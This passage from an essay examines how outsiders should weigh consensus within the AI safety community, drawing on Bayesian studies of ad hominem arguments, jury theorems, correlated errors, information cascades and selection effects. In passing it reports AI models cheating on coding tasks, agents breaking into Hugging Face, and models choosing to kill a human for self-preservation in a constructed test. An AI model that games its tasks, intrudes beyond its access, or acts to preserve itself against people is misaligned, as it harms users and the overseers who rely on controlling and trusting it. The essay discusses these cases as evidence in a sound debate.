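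A weak argument can also count against its own conclusion. Hahn and other colleagues have modelled how people are damned by faint praise, when weak positive information about someone makes others think less of them. If a referee praises only a job applicant's punctuality and good manners, the employer will wonder why the referee didn't mention the applicant's work. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021) links the strength of this effect to what listeners expect of the speaker. A referee who barely knows the applicant may have had nothing better to say, so the faint praise does no harm.

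Members of the AI safety community can draw the same inference about their critics. Aikin (2025), in *Three Puzzles with Ad Hominem Arguments*, describes people who take insults as indirect confirmation of their own case, reasoning that their opponents would have used better objections if they had any. The inference is reasonable only if the critics would have known of any better objections and had an incentive to use them. A Fox News interview, for example, is a poor place to look for the technical case against AI risk.

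Aikin adds a reason for people on either side to distrust such inferences. In an experiment he cites, readers of a balanced article about nanotechnology saw either hostile comments beneath it or none. The hostile comments made readers who already had a view hold it more strongly. Being called a cultist, or reading insults aimed at people who have been, probably has a similar effect.

### Experiments on discounting a source

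Several psychologists have tested whether people discount a source as Bayes' rule recommends. Their main rivals belong to a school called pragma-dialectics, which treats a fallacy as a breach of the rules of discussion. Under its freedom rule, people must not stop each other from putting forward a view. Frans van Eemeren and his colleagues found that participants considered personal attacks that broke this rule less reasonable than a reply that didn't. Of these attacks, participants rated plain abuse least reasonable and accusations of hypocrisy most reasonable.

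Oaksford and Hahn object that when two attacks break the same rule, one can be far more convincing than the other. They imagine a politician called Jones who moralises about the family. One critic replies that somebody once saw Jones arguing with his wife, and another that Jones cheats on her. The second reply is much more convincing because of what it reveals about Jones. In their own experiment, they therefore measured how convincing people found the arguments, varying the reliability of the source, how strongly participants already believed the conclusion, and whether the argument was for or against it. A Bayesian model fitted the results very well. Breaking the freedom rule made no detectable difference, although the researchers said this finding needed further experiments.

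Bhatia and Oaksford (2015), in *Discounting testimony with the argument ad hominem*, ran a version of van Eemeren's experiment that measured changes in belief. They concluded that pragma-dialectics couldn't explain the results, and that people are extremely sensitive to whether a criticism is relevant to the truth. They doubt that jurors can suppress this sensitivity when a judge tells them to disregard a witness's bad character.

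A good fit is less impressive when researchers can adjust a model to match their data. Harris, Hsu and Madsen (2012), in *Because Hitler did it!*, avoided this problem in three experiments on the argument that something is bad because Hitler did it. On a Bayesian view, the argument's strength depends on how much more likely Hitler was to do something if it was bad than if it was good. Participants supplied these probabilities themselves in the first two experiments, and the researchers gave them frequencies in the third. The researchers then used these numbers, with no adjustable quantities, to calculate how convincing the argument should be, and participants' ratings matched the calculations well.

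These results suggest that people discount sources consistently with their other beliefs, but those beliefs may be wrong. Someone who wrongly thinks that every AI researcher copies Yudkowsky may discount the researchers by exactly the amount that belief warrants. "Extremely sensitive" also fits poorly with the finding by Barnes and colleagues that participants took almost no notice when they read that a scientist was sloppy.

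"A cult believes it" has the same form as "Hitler did it", and whether it is a good argument depends on the probabilities. Doomsday cults have always been wrong, as people sometimes point out, but so has everyone else who predicted the end of the world by a date now past. That record is a reason to start with a low probability of extinction. An outsider who has already done so would count the same fact twice by lowering it again because a cult made the prediction. The cult's belief would be further evidence against extinction only if its members were more likely to predict extinction when it wasn't coming than when it was.

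### Which argument to check

Outsiders who want to check the argument must first find a statement of it. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the AI safety community has no standard argument and no single text that unites it. The three founded Mechanize, and the company's critics tell them that its work will destroy the world. They settled for answering *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, as the closest thing to a standard argument.

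Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI systems trained with anything like current methods will end up with preferences very different from ours, and that once powerful enough, these systems will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. Barnett and colleagues object that the main chapter on this contains parables and effectively no empirical research. The closest thing to evidence they found was a list in the online appendix, which includes Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheating on coding tasks and Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". They argue that cheating and antisemitism are distinctly human failings, so the list is better evidence for human-like drives than for alien ones.

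Barnett and colleagues complain more generally that nothing could count against the theory. Yudkowsky and Soares give little weight to friendly behaviour from chatbots, because companies train them to behave that way whatever is going on inside. Barnett and colleagues say one could argue the same way about a co-worker who brings in homemade cookies, since one of the many possible motives for sharing food is to poison the office.

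They conclude that the book's method is closer to theology than to science, because the book uses long chains of abstract reasoning to support claims about nonexistent, immensely powerful beings, and ends in an apocalypse. But they say it would be unfair to dismiss Yudkowsky and Soares by simply calling them religious leaders. Their criticism is about how the book argues, which readers can check by reading it.

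The charge is partly right. If bad behaviour supports the theory of alien drives, then good behaviour must count against it, though not necessarily by the same amount. Suppose an AI with alien drives had a 20 per cent chance of some flagrant lapse during a test, and an AI with benign drives had a 5 per cent chance. A lapse would be four times as likely from the AI with alien drives. A clean test would be about 0.84 times as likely (0.80 / 0.95), which is only slight evidence against alien drives. Many clean tests would add up, though, so Yudkowsky and Soares can't dismiss friendly behaviour indefinitely. The point about cookies is weaker, because we trust co-workers based on long experience with human beings, and how far that experience applies to AI is in dispute.

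Barnett and colleagues also relied on how rarely people catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone. Eight months after they wrote, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. That is far less serious than a plot to kill everyone, but it makes the record of AI behaviour less reassuring than it was.

Someone reposted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, where readers made two main replies. One was that the alien preferences are irrelevant, because an AI whose preferences merely differed from ours could be dangerous if it were powerful enough, just as a superintelligent human might be. On this view, critics should answer the strongest version of the argument, even if they have to assemble it from several texts. Another reader objected that an argument repaired this way is no longer the one Yudkowsky and Soares made. Both replies have merit. Refuting the book doesn't refute every argument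 for fearing AI, and Yudkowsky and Soares can't take credit for a better one that they didn't make.

The second reply was that dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are much more capable, so the lack of evidence today proves little. If that is right, Barnett and colleagues are wrong to treat the missing evidence as a serious problem for the theory, but its supporters still need another reason to believe it.

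An outsider could start instead with the two premises that Cappelen and his colleagues discuss, which are short and clear, but most of the disagreement would reappear as soon as anyone tried to support the second. The variety of arguments also weakens screening off, because an outsider who has checked one argument hasn't checked whatever persuaded the members who rely on different ones. Those members may have further good arguments, or they may have settled on the conclusion first and looked for arguments afterwards.

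### What careful reading can miss

Even a good reader has to take some premises on trust. One item on Yudkowsky and Soares's list is that several AI models chose to kill a human to preserve themselves, in a hypothetical scenario that Anthropic constructed. Few readers will repeat the experiment, so their confidence in it depends on how much they trust Anthropic's account. In *Argument Content and Argument Source*, Hahn, Harris and Corner found in two studies that the strength of an argument's content and the reliability of its source combine multiplicatively, so an unreliable source weakens strong content more than weak content.

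An argument can also mislead by leaving things out. Aikin points out that young adults carrying book bags on a college campus are probably students, but that this inference is much weaker if they are also wearing visitor badges. Someone told only about the book bags relies on the speaker to have looked for badges and to mention any. Aikin accepts that a speaker's character never makes an argument valid or invalid, but he thinks it can still be a reason to doubt one's own assessment, particularly when the reasoning is so technical that it may only look rigorous.

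Novices often can't tell whether an argument is sound. For example, Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI to evolution, which gave humans tastes that nobody would have predicted. Barnett and colleagues answer that evolution can adjust only the genome, which holds very little information compared with a brain, whereas gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, adjusts every parameter. They therefore expect developers to have much more control over an AI's preferences. A reader on the forum replied that gradient descent makes all those adjustments by following a rule simple enough to fit easily into DNA, so developers have much less control than the number of parameters suggests. A novice might well find each point convincing until they read the next one.

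Alexander described this experience in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013). A friend in business had complained that he couldn't find employees with the basic skill of believing arguments, by which he meant accepting a valid argument's conclusion even when it is unpopular or inconvenient. Alexander replied that most people are right not to do this. He had once read Immanuel Velikovsky's eccentric rewriting of ancient history and found it obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals and found those obviously correct, until the replies to them convinced him that Velikovsky was right after all. Other cranks, whose theories contradicted Velikovsky's, persuaded him just as easily. He decided that when a field's false arguments sound as convincing to him as its true ones, he should ignore how they sound and accept what the field's professors believe. He still trusts his own judgement on most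 subjects.

In the earlier example, this would reduce the ratio for the outsider's own reading from 2 to about 1, so they would still be at 50 per cent after reading the argument. Endorsement by independent experts would take them to 75 per cent, and endorsement by conformists to 53. The gap is 22 percentage points, compared with 17 for the outsider who could partly check the argument, so evidence of conformity matters more to people who are less able to judge for themselves. Alexander's policy is also harder to follow for AI than for ancient history. He had no particular reason to think the professors were copying one another, but an outsider who wants to defer to AI researchers has to find out how many of them reached their opinions independently.

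## Counting how many independent opinions the agreement contains

Suppose twenty walkers come down the path and each tells the hiker that the hut is open. If each has been to the hut and is as reliable as she took the first man to be, their reports multiply to a likelihood ratio of about 3.5 billion (3 to the twentieth power), and she can be confident that it is open. If all twenty read it in the same guidebook, their reports are no better evidence than the guidebook alone. Gyges's remark about a smokescreen implies that agreement within the AI safety community is like agreement among the walkers who read the same guidebook.

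### Condorcet's jury theorem

The usual argument for trusting large numbers of people goes back to a 1785 essay by the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician. If each member of a jury has the same better-than-even chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and the jurors make their mistakes independently, the majority is more likely to be right than any single juror. Its chance of being right approaches certainty as the jury grows. According to *Challenging the majority rule in matters of truth* (Lahno, 2014), Condorcet never stated this theorem explicitly, and the economist Duncan Black first did so in 1958.

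If each juror is right 70 per cent of the time, the majority of a three-person jury is right 78 per cent of the time. That rises to 92 per cent with eleven jurors and more than 99.99 per cent with 101. If a hundred or so AI researchers met Condorcet's conditions, their majority would almost always be right, even if each had fairly mediocre judgement.

One condition is that each juror is right more than half the time. If each is right only 40 per cent of the time, a majority of 101 jurors is right about 2 per cent of the time, so adding jurors makes the majority less reliable. Nobody knows whether AI experts are right more than half the time when they judge whether humanity will survive.

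Lahno points out that the theorem also assumes a juror is equally reliable whichever way they vote, but real experts often aren't. A smoke alarm that catches every fire but also goes off when someone makes toast is very reliable when silent and much less reliable when ringing. People who have spent years looking for ways that AI could go wrong may be similar. If so, their warnings are weaker evidence of danger than their reassurance would be of safety.

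Independence is the condition that matters most here, and it is easy to misunderstand. Two people can agree often and still be independent. In *Belief Dependence*, the philosopher Zach Barnett (not the Barnett of Mechanize) gives the example of two students, Beth and Chad, who each answer five questions in six correctly. They must agree at least two-thirds of the time because both are usually right. Their answers are independent if, once we fix what the right answer is, learning what Beth wrote doesn't change the probability of what Chad wrote. Independent jurors can therefore agree because they all see the truth, but not because they share a tendency to make the same mistakes.

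### The effective number of opinions

Most real groups fall between full independence and copying. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources carries as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. That smaller number is the effective number of opinions.

The simplest case involves n people who estimate the same quantity and are equally accurate. Statisticians measure the spread of each person's errors by its variance, σ². The correlation between any two people's errors is ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Averaging m independent estimates gives an error variance of σ²/m. Averaging n correlated ones gives σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives:

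effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Error correlation ρ | 10 people | 100 people | 1,000 people | Ceiling (1/ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

So with a correlation of 0.3, which doesn't sound very high, a hundred people who agree carry the information of about three. The reason is that each person's error has a private part and a part that everyone shares. Averaging gets rid of the private parts, because some are too high and others too low, but it leaves the shared part untouched however many people join in. Clemen and Winkler warn that the value of each additional source can fall very rapidly. A 1991 follow-up article put the practical question in its title, *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*

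The formula also shows why one outsider can add more to the effective number of opinions than a crowd of colleagues. If a hundred people's errors have a correlation of 0.5, their effective number is 1.98. Adding another 900 people from the same circle would raise it by about 0.02, while adding one equally accurate person whose errors are unrelated to theirs would raise it by 1.

Nobody has measured ρ for the AI safety community, so reading an answer off the table would mean guessing its value. Measuring it would require many similar questions on which the same people gave estimates and the truth later became known, and there is no such set of questions about extinction. Members' errors on easier questions, such as when AI will pass some test, might be much more or less correlated than their errors about extinction.

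We can't infer ρ from how much members disagree, either. Suppose one mistaken assumption makes everyone's estimate 20 percentage points too high, and people then differ by up to 10 points either way for independent reasons. An observer would see a range of opinion but couldn't detect the shared error from it.

### How an information cascade forms

People can come to share an error even when everybody thinks carefully and nobody is under pressure. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992), by the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, shows how this can happen through an information cascade, in which people sensibly copy earlier choices, so their agreement adds no new information.

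In a hypothetical case, people judge one after another whether an argument is sound, and before anyone reads it, the chance that it is sound is 50 per cent. Each person reads it alone and forms a private impression, which is right 70 per cent of the time. They then announce a verdict, having heard the earlier verdicts but not the impressions or reasons behind them.

1. Ada goes first. She has only her impression, so she announces it.
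2. If Ben's impression matches Ada's verdict, he repeats the verdict. If it doesn't, the two cancel out, and he tosses a coin.
3. Suppose that both said "sound" but Carl's impression is that the argument is unsound. Ada's verdict cancels his impression, since it reveals an impression exactly as reliable as his own. Ben's verdict tips the balance. After hearing Ada, Ben would have said "sound" 85 per cent of the time if the argument were sound and 65 per cent of the time if it weren't. So Carl says "sound" too.
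4. Carl would also have said "sound" if he had liked the argument, so his verdict tells Dora nothing about his impression. She is now in the position Carl was in, and so is everyone after her.

If Ada and Ben disagree, their verdicts cancel and the third person starts afresh. Overall, the first two people start a correct cascade 59.5 per cent of the time and a wrong one 19.5 per cent of the time. The group therefore eventually settles on the wrong answer about 25 per cent of the time (19.5 / 79), whether ten people join or ten thousand. That is only slightly better than one person reading alone, who would be wrong 30 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 101 people who wrote down their impressions before hearing anyone else's would be wrong less than once in 10,000 votes.

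Nobody in this story is foolish or servile. Carl gives himself the best chance of being right by ignoring his own impression, but this leaves Dora worse off because she never learns what it was. Rich and Liu (2024), in *The Independence Thesis in Practice*, use the philosophers' term "independence thesis" for the general point that rational members can make up an irrational group and irrational members a rational one. They suggest treating cascades as a matter of cooperation in the search for knowledge, where people who announce their own impression when it would be safer to copy are doing the rest of the group a favour.

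In *Broad Timelines*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion about when powerful AI will arrive, one contributor says they usually state probabilities close to the view they held before deferring to anyone, "to avoid deference cascades". They add that this view is hard to separate from the one they hold after deferring, because it comes partly from talking to a wide range of people.

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the theory in a laboratory in the 1990s with two urns, one holding two light balls and one dark, the other two dark and one light. The experimenters chose one urn without telling participants which. Each participant saw one ball drawn in private, then announced a guess about the urn and was paid if it was right. Cascades formed in most of the rounds where the draws made one possible, and some settled on the wrong urn. But people copy less readily than the theory predicts.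 Georg Weizsäcker (2010) pooled the data from 13 such experiments and found that the average participant went against their own information only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1, although anything better than even odds should have been enough.

The model also fits the AI safety community poorly in one important respect. Carl goes wrong because he hears verdicts without reasons, while members of the community publish their reasons at length. A p(doom) of 12 per cent also gives more information than a verdict of "sound" or "unsound". Cascades are more likely where people see only others' choices, such as which career to enter or which open letter to sign. Cascades are also fragile, because everybody in one can work out that it rests on very little, so modest new evidence can reverse it. A belief that survives decades of argument and contrary evidence isn't a cascade in this sense,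 though people may hold it for worse reasons.

### The guru and his followers

The cult accusation describes a simpler arrangement, in which members just believe the leader. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, used this case to argue against the idea that a novice should side with the larger group of experts. He imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The followers are exactly as reliable as the guru, but Goldman argued that their agreement should count for nothing once a novice has taken the guru's opinion into account.

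His proof uses likelihood ratios. The ratio for the guru and one follower together is the guru's own ratio multiplied by this fraction:

probability that the follower agrees with the guru if the claim is true / probability that the follower agrees with the guru if the claim is false

A blind follower agrees whether the guru is right or wrong, so the fraction is 1/1 and the total doesn't change. Goldman noticed that the same holds for someone who agrees with the guru only 80 per cent of the time, as long as that rate doesn't depend on whether the guru is right. The fraction is then 0.8/0.8, which is still 1. Goldman called such a person a non-discriminating reflector. A second believer adds something only if they are more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false.

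He described two ways this can happen. The second believer may have reached the view independently of the guru, as a separate eyewitness would. Or they may have heard the guru's reasons, looked for objections the guru hadn't considered, and found that those objections failed. In the second case, the believer got the view from the guru but might have rejected it.

The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice who has no information about whether experts are independent should presume that they are. Goldman disagreed, saying that people who work in the same field are very commonly influenced by the same third person, even if they never influence each other. Goldman's point seems right for AI safety, where so many people read the same websites.

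David Coady thinks Goldman's principle is false. In the abstract of *When experts disagree*, Coady (2007) offers a qualified defence of going by the numbers. In one of his examples, people who believe a weather forecaster can't forecast the weather themselves, but they may be good judges of forecasters. If many sensible people who know her record trust her, that is a reason to trust her more. Alves and Posselt explain in their Portuguese-language survey of the debate, *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, that Coady regards such followers as "meta-experts", who can identify experts reliably.

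Coady is right about the forecaster, but Goldman's fraction can handle that case. Suppose a novice thinks a guru is equally likely to be a real expert, who endorses 90 per cent of true claims and 10 per cent of false ones, or a fraud, who endorses half of each. To the novice, the guru is then 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times as likely to endorse a claim if it is true as if it is false. The ratio rises to about 3.3 if the guru has a follower who would accept a real expert with probability 0.8 and a fraud with probability 0.4, because the follower's trust makes it more likely that the guru is an expert. More followers who had each examined the guru's record for themselves would raise it further, but never above 9, the ratio for someone known to be a real expert.

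Coady makes a similar claim about rumours. He argues that people tend to pass on the ones they find plausible, so a rumour usually becomes more credible as it spreads. Alexandra (2014), in a review of Coady's book *What to Believe Now*, accepts the point about experts but not the one about rumours. He says that members of a group that shares false beliefs will find further false claims plausible, and cites the spread of the blood libel among anti-Semites in medieval Europe.

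Alexandra does allow that workplace rumours tend to be accurate and to become more accurate over time. He says this is because the people who hear a rumour care about the subject, some of them have information that would expose a false one, and everyone in a small, stable group learns whom to believe. The AI safety community shares some of these features. Its members care a great deal about getting AI right, and they remember who has made good arguments. But people who hear that their office will close in March find out in March whether the rumour was true, while nobody in AI safety has yet been able to find out who was right about extinction.

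### Copying, checking and using the same method

Jennifer Lackey went further than Coady, arguing that there is no good account of the kind of dependence that makes an opinion worthless. Zach Barnett presents her argument as one about how people depend on a source. In one example, Chad takes an exam answer from Beth. If he checks her answer, or at least considers whether she is good at logic, he relies on her autonomously, and his agreement is worth something. If he merely parrots her, his agreement is worthless, but Lackey attributes this to his irrationality rather than his dependence.

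Alves and Posselt use an example to show that a second opinion can add support even when it is partly dependent on the first. Two experts separately read a new book and come to believe its conclusion. The book is their only evidence. A novice who hears from both has more reason to accept the conclusion than a novice who hears from one, because each expert used their own knowledge to judge the book.

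Zach Barnett defends the traditional view with a different test, which is whether someone could have predicted the agreement in advance. If we knew that Chad would write whatever Beth wrote, then seeing him do it tells us nothing. If he might have corrected her, his agreement is informative. Beth, who is right five times in six, makes an answer about 83 per cent probable on her own. If Chad copies her but would catch half of her mistakes, their agreement makes it 91 per cent. If he worked alone and is as good as she is, it becomes 96 per cent. (These figures assume two possible answers, which were equally likely at the start.)

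Whether people's agreement is predictable matters even if they have never met. In another of Barnett's examples, Dawn judges a chicken's sex by its head movements and says it is female, while millions of other people judge it by its strut and say it is male. Both methods are 90 per cent reliable, and nobody ever misapplies them. Barnett concludes that an onlooker should be undecided, because the millions are bound to agree with each other and so count as one opinion. They would still count as one if each had discovered the method alone.

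Two of his cases are useful for reading lists of p(doom) figures. In one, Chad copies Beth's answer unless he rolls a six on a die, in which case he writes the opposite. His answers contain only her opinion and some noise. Likewise, a person who takes Yudkowsky's estimate and arbitrarily lowers it hasn't formed an independent opinion. In the other case, someone surveys three reliable friends and adopts the majority view. She may be more reliable than any one of them, but her view adds nothing for an observer who has already counted theirs.

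### Shared evidence and shared error

A group that relies on one source isn't necessarily wrong. Lahno uses the example of a blood test for prostate cancer, which can also come back high because of a harmless swelling. Suppose a man has a 10 per cent chance of having the cancer, and a high result occurs in 80 per cent of men with it and 20 per cent of men without it. A high result raises his chance to about 31 per cent. If a hundred doctors read the same laboratory report and all confirm that the result is high, his chance is still 31 per cent. The doctors have made no mistake, but they all rely on the same test, so he should give their agreement the full weight of one test.

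If the laboratory mixed up the samples, the hundred doctors share an error as well as a source. The test should then count for nothing, and his chance returns to 10 per cent. Learning that a group shares a source is a reason to stop counting each member as a separate opinion, but we have to examine the source to find out whether it is reliable. Almost all climate scientists rely on the same few temperature records, and this doesn't discredit them, because the records have survived a great deal of hostile checking.

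Many people count a shared source more than once. Sami Yousif, Rosie Aboody and Frank Keil (2019) demonstrated this in *The Illusion of Consensus*. Participants read several articles that supported the same conclusion. For some, the articles drew on different primary sources, and for others they all drew on one. Across four experiments, both groups were about equally confident in the conclusion, even when they had just said that several independent sources would be more believable than one source repeated.

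Later work suggests that people judge consensus better than the original study implied. Saoirse Connor Desai, Belinda Xie and Brett Hayes (2022) reproduced the illusion when it was unclear whether the primary sources were independent of each other. When they made the independence obvious, participants gave more weight to the genuine consensus. Some participants in the original study may therefore have suspected that the "different" sources had a common origin too, which is often a reasonable suspicion. News readers in September 2026 rarely had the information to tell whether sources were independent. They saw dozens of stories about the danger of extinction, many of which traced back to the posts by Coxon and Hubinger.

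### Where estimates of AI risk come from

Most members of the AI safety community disagree with Yudkowsky, the supposed guru, so the pure guru model doesn't describe them. Yudkowsky thinks catastrophe is nearly certain if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods. Christiano's estimates are far lower, and he has debated Yudkowsky publicly and at length about how AI will develop. Different numbers don't prove independence, as Chad's die shows, but people who publish detailed objections to part of someone's argument have at least taken the second of Goldman's routes.

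Their estimates still draw on a small literature. Its best-known books are Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), *The Precipice* (2020) by the philosopher Toby Ord, and the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares. Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe from AI at about one in ten over the next century. He worked at the institute that Bostrom directed, so an outsider shouldn't treat the two books as separate discoveries. Joseph Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* split the argument into six steps and multiplied their probabilities to get about 5 per cent by 2070, which he later raised to more than 10. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" used the computation done by brains and by evolution to estimate how much computing power it would take to train an AI that could transform the world, and when that might happen. Carlsmith and Cotra both worked for Open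 Philanthropy, then the largest funder in the field.

An October 2022 survey asked users of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum whose views on when advanced AI would arrive they deferred to most, and 91 people answered. The two most common answers were the respondent's own judgement and Cotra, each at least twice as common as any other. Christiano, Yudkowsky, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, came next. The organisers thought some of these people's views depended on similar assumptions or arguments, and grouped Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano together. Counting these three and all their readers as separate opinions therefore means counting some of the same reasoning many times.

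The survey was small, recruited volunteers, and asked only about dates, which are one ingredient of a p(doom). It probably also understated deference, because people in a movement that values independent thinking don't like to admit to it. Someone who reads Cotra's report and finds it convincing may sincerely describe the result as their own judgement. As with Alves and Posselt's two experts, that reader's agreement adds evidence only if they could have found a flaw.

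Open Philanthropy asked people from inside and outside the community to review Carlsmith's report and give their own probabilities, which ranged from far below 1 per cent to more than 75 per cent. Reading the same report clearly didn't lead them all to adopt Carlsmith's estimate. They may still have shared the report's omissions, since people who assign probabilities to six steps that someone else chose are less likely to notice that a step is missing.

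Some people reached similar fears before the community existed, so they couldn't have copied Yudkowsky. In 1951 Alan Turing said that we should expect thinking machines to take control at some stage. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned about machines that we can't interrupt and whose purpose we didn't choose carefully enough. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine would design still better ones, and that it would be the last invention we would need to make if it were docile enough to tell us how to control it. But Good had worked with Turing during the war, so the three may count as fewer than three independent opinions. They also wrote before anyone could test a modern AI system.

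Among living people, Hinton comes closest to having formed an independent opinion. He became alarmed late in his career, largely because he concluded that digital systems can share what they learn far more efficiently than brains can. His published estimate of 10 to 20 per cent is less independent than his reasoning. He said in 2024 that his own impression of the risk was above 50 per cent, and that he quotes a lower number because other people think the danger is smaller. Anyone who averages his published estimate with those people's estimates counts their opinions twice.

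Most of the others have closer ties. Hubinger worked at Yudkowsky's research institute before he joined Anthropic, though he has since run experiments on models there and so has evidence of his own. Coxon and Tsimerman both had ties to the community before they spoke out, and Gowers read its arguments critically but didn't arrive at them independently. The 1,100 company employees who signed the letter in July 2026 have seen systems that outsiders haven't, but they work at a handful of firms and have largely seen the same systems. Opinions within these firms and circles are also correlated because of how people came to join them.

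The number of independent opinions also depends on the premise. Many investors, chipmakers and government officials who have never read Yudkowsky now believe that AI systems will become extremely powerful, and they can watch the systems improve for themselves. They also influence one another, but their errors share fewer causes with those of the AI safety community. By contrast, people who believe that extremely powerful systems would destroy humanity mostly rely on versions of one argument, developed by Yudkowsky, Bostrom and a few others, that almost any goal would give a powerful system reasons to gain resources and resist interference. An outsider should therefore count far fewer independent opinions in the agreement on the second premise than in the agreement on the first.

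## Checking who joins, who leaves and who answers surveys

A group can also come to agree without its members copying each other. Nearly everyone who finishes the tenth volume of a fantasy series likes the series, because readers who disliked the first volume stopped there. This is a selection effect, a distortion that occurs when the people we count have been filtered by something related to their beliefs. The AI safety community could have reached broad agreement in the same way, even if every member reasoned alone and lost nothing by dissenting.

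### Readers who get to the end

If people stop reading a long argument when they reject a step, most of those who know the whole argument will accept it, whether or not it is sound. This weakens a common reply to people who doubt the case for AI risk, which is that those who know the arguments well mostly accept them. The economist Philip Trammell discusses this reply in the essay *But Have They Engaged with the Arguments?*

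Suppose that 1,000 people hear an argument, and the ones it persuades form a group. 300 people join if the argument is sound, and 200 join if it isn't. An outsider who meets the group would find in either case that every member accepts the argument, so the members' agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1.

The useful figure is the share of people who joined after hearing the argument. If the outsider could pick one of the original 1,000 at random, that person would be 1.5 times as likely to have joined if the argument was sound as if it was unsound (0.3/0.2). Finding that the person hadn't joined would be slight evidence against the argument, with a ratio of 0.875 (0.7/0.8). But outsiders usually see only the members. A group of 300 could have come from 1,000 people who heard a sound argument or from 1,500 who heard an unsound one, and nobody records how many people heard about AI risk and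 weren't convinced.

Readers who reject one step of an argument may not read the rest, so agreement can be higher among those who finish it than among those who started. Suppose an argument has five steps, 80 per cent of the readers who reach each step accept it, and the others give up. Of 1,000 readers, 410 reach the fifth step and 328 accept it. Agreement is therefore 80 per cent among those who read the whole argument, but about 33 per cent among those who started it. A supporter could truthfully cite the first figure and a critic the second.

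If the argument were unsound, perhaps only 75 per cent of readers would accept each step, and 24 per cent of those who started would reach the conclusion. Agreement from someone who read to the end would then have a likelihood ratio of about 1.07 (0.80/0.75), compared with about 1.4 (0.33/0.24) for agreement from a randomly chosen person who started. An outsider who hears only from people who finished therefore misses most of the evidence.

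None of this makes the argument bad. These percentages are shares of readers, whereas those in Pinker's chain were probabilities. Nearly everybody would give up on a sound proof in advanced mathematics. People also give up for poor reasons, such as boredom or a feeling that the conclusion is silly, so someone who stopped at the first step isn't a good judge of the fifth.

### People who leave

Departures can remove evidence too. Suppose all 100 members of a group are worried about AI, and new research convinces 30 of them that the danger is small. If those 30 leave for other work, a survey of the remaining 70 will still show unanimous concern.

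Who joins and who leaves an AI company can make its staff either more or less worried overall. Coxon was worried enough to resign, and others as worried presumably never applied. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who puts the chance of human extinction at 10 per cent or more, says he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. So the people who stay include some who do so because they are worried, as well as some who aren't worried. Marks remarked that concern at Anthropic rises with seniority. People there may become more worried as they learn more, or the company's first recruits may have been its most worried and now be its most senior staff.

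Nanda was interviewed for a video series by Palisade Research, a non-profit that broadly agrees with Coxon. The series features twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, several of whom talk openly about extinction. SMARTmania notes that Palisade itself calls the sample unrepresentative. Palisade found participants through its own contacts, people with something to say were more likely to accept, and members of safety teams are overrepresented. The interviews show that there are insiders who talk openly about extinction and what their reasons are, but not how common they are.

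### Which arguments people find

The arguments a reader meets also depend on which ones people looked for and passed on. The forecaster Nuño Sempere has given this as a reason for scepticism about AI risk. Suppose there are ten good arguments on each side of a question. Researchers who work full-time on one side find eight of theirs, and critics who take an occasional interest find two of theirs. A reader who checks all ten published arguments and finds them all sound will think the evidence favours the first side when it is evenly balanced.

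This also limits screening off, because a reader can't check good replies that nobody has bothered to write. The worry was more serious when few people outside the community paid attention to it. By 2026 the search for objections had become less one-sided, because Matthew Barnett and his colleagues at Mechanize have an obvious incentive to find them, as does any company that wants to keep building AI.

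### When selection does no harm

Experts in every field are self-selected. People who aren't interested in rocks don't become geologists, for example, but we don't distrust geology for that reason. If self-selection alone made experts' agreement worthless, we would also have to disregard agreement among doctors and engineers.

Fields differ in whether people join or leave because of their views on the disputed claim. People become cardiologists because they like medicine or want a secure career, and hardly anyone chooses cardiology because of a prior conviction about stents, the small tubes that hold arteries open. Cardiologists who come to doubt stents remain cardiologists, and cardiologists ran the 2017 trial in which stents did little more for patients with stable chest pain than a sham operation. By contrast, people rarely train as homeopaths unless they already think homeopathy works,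 and those who stop believing in it tend to stop practising.

Surveys of professional philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers found that roughly 70 per cent of specialists in the philosophy of religion accept or lean towards theism, compared with fewer than 20 per cent of philosophers generally. The specialists may know better arguments, or believers may be more likely to specialise. The survey figures fit both explanations, so it would help to know what the specialists believed before they chose the subject and how many changed their minds afterwards.

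Many members of the AI safety community joined because they already thought AI was dangerous, and in this the community resembles the homeopaths. It resembles them less in who leaves. Many longtermists would devote a career to averting even a 1 per cent chance of extinction, so a member whose estimate falls from 30 per cent to 3 has no strong reason to leave. Like cardiologists, members who work on AI models run experiments that can surprise them, although no experiment reveals the outcome they fear most.

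For these reasons, outsiders can learn more from the opinions of people who came to the field before they had a view on the danger. Hinton did, and so probably did most people who publish machine learning research, so it is worth asking AI researchers in general.

Selection can also skew expert surveys. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about their field's potential.

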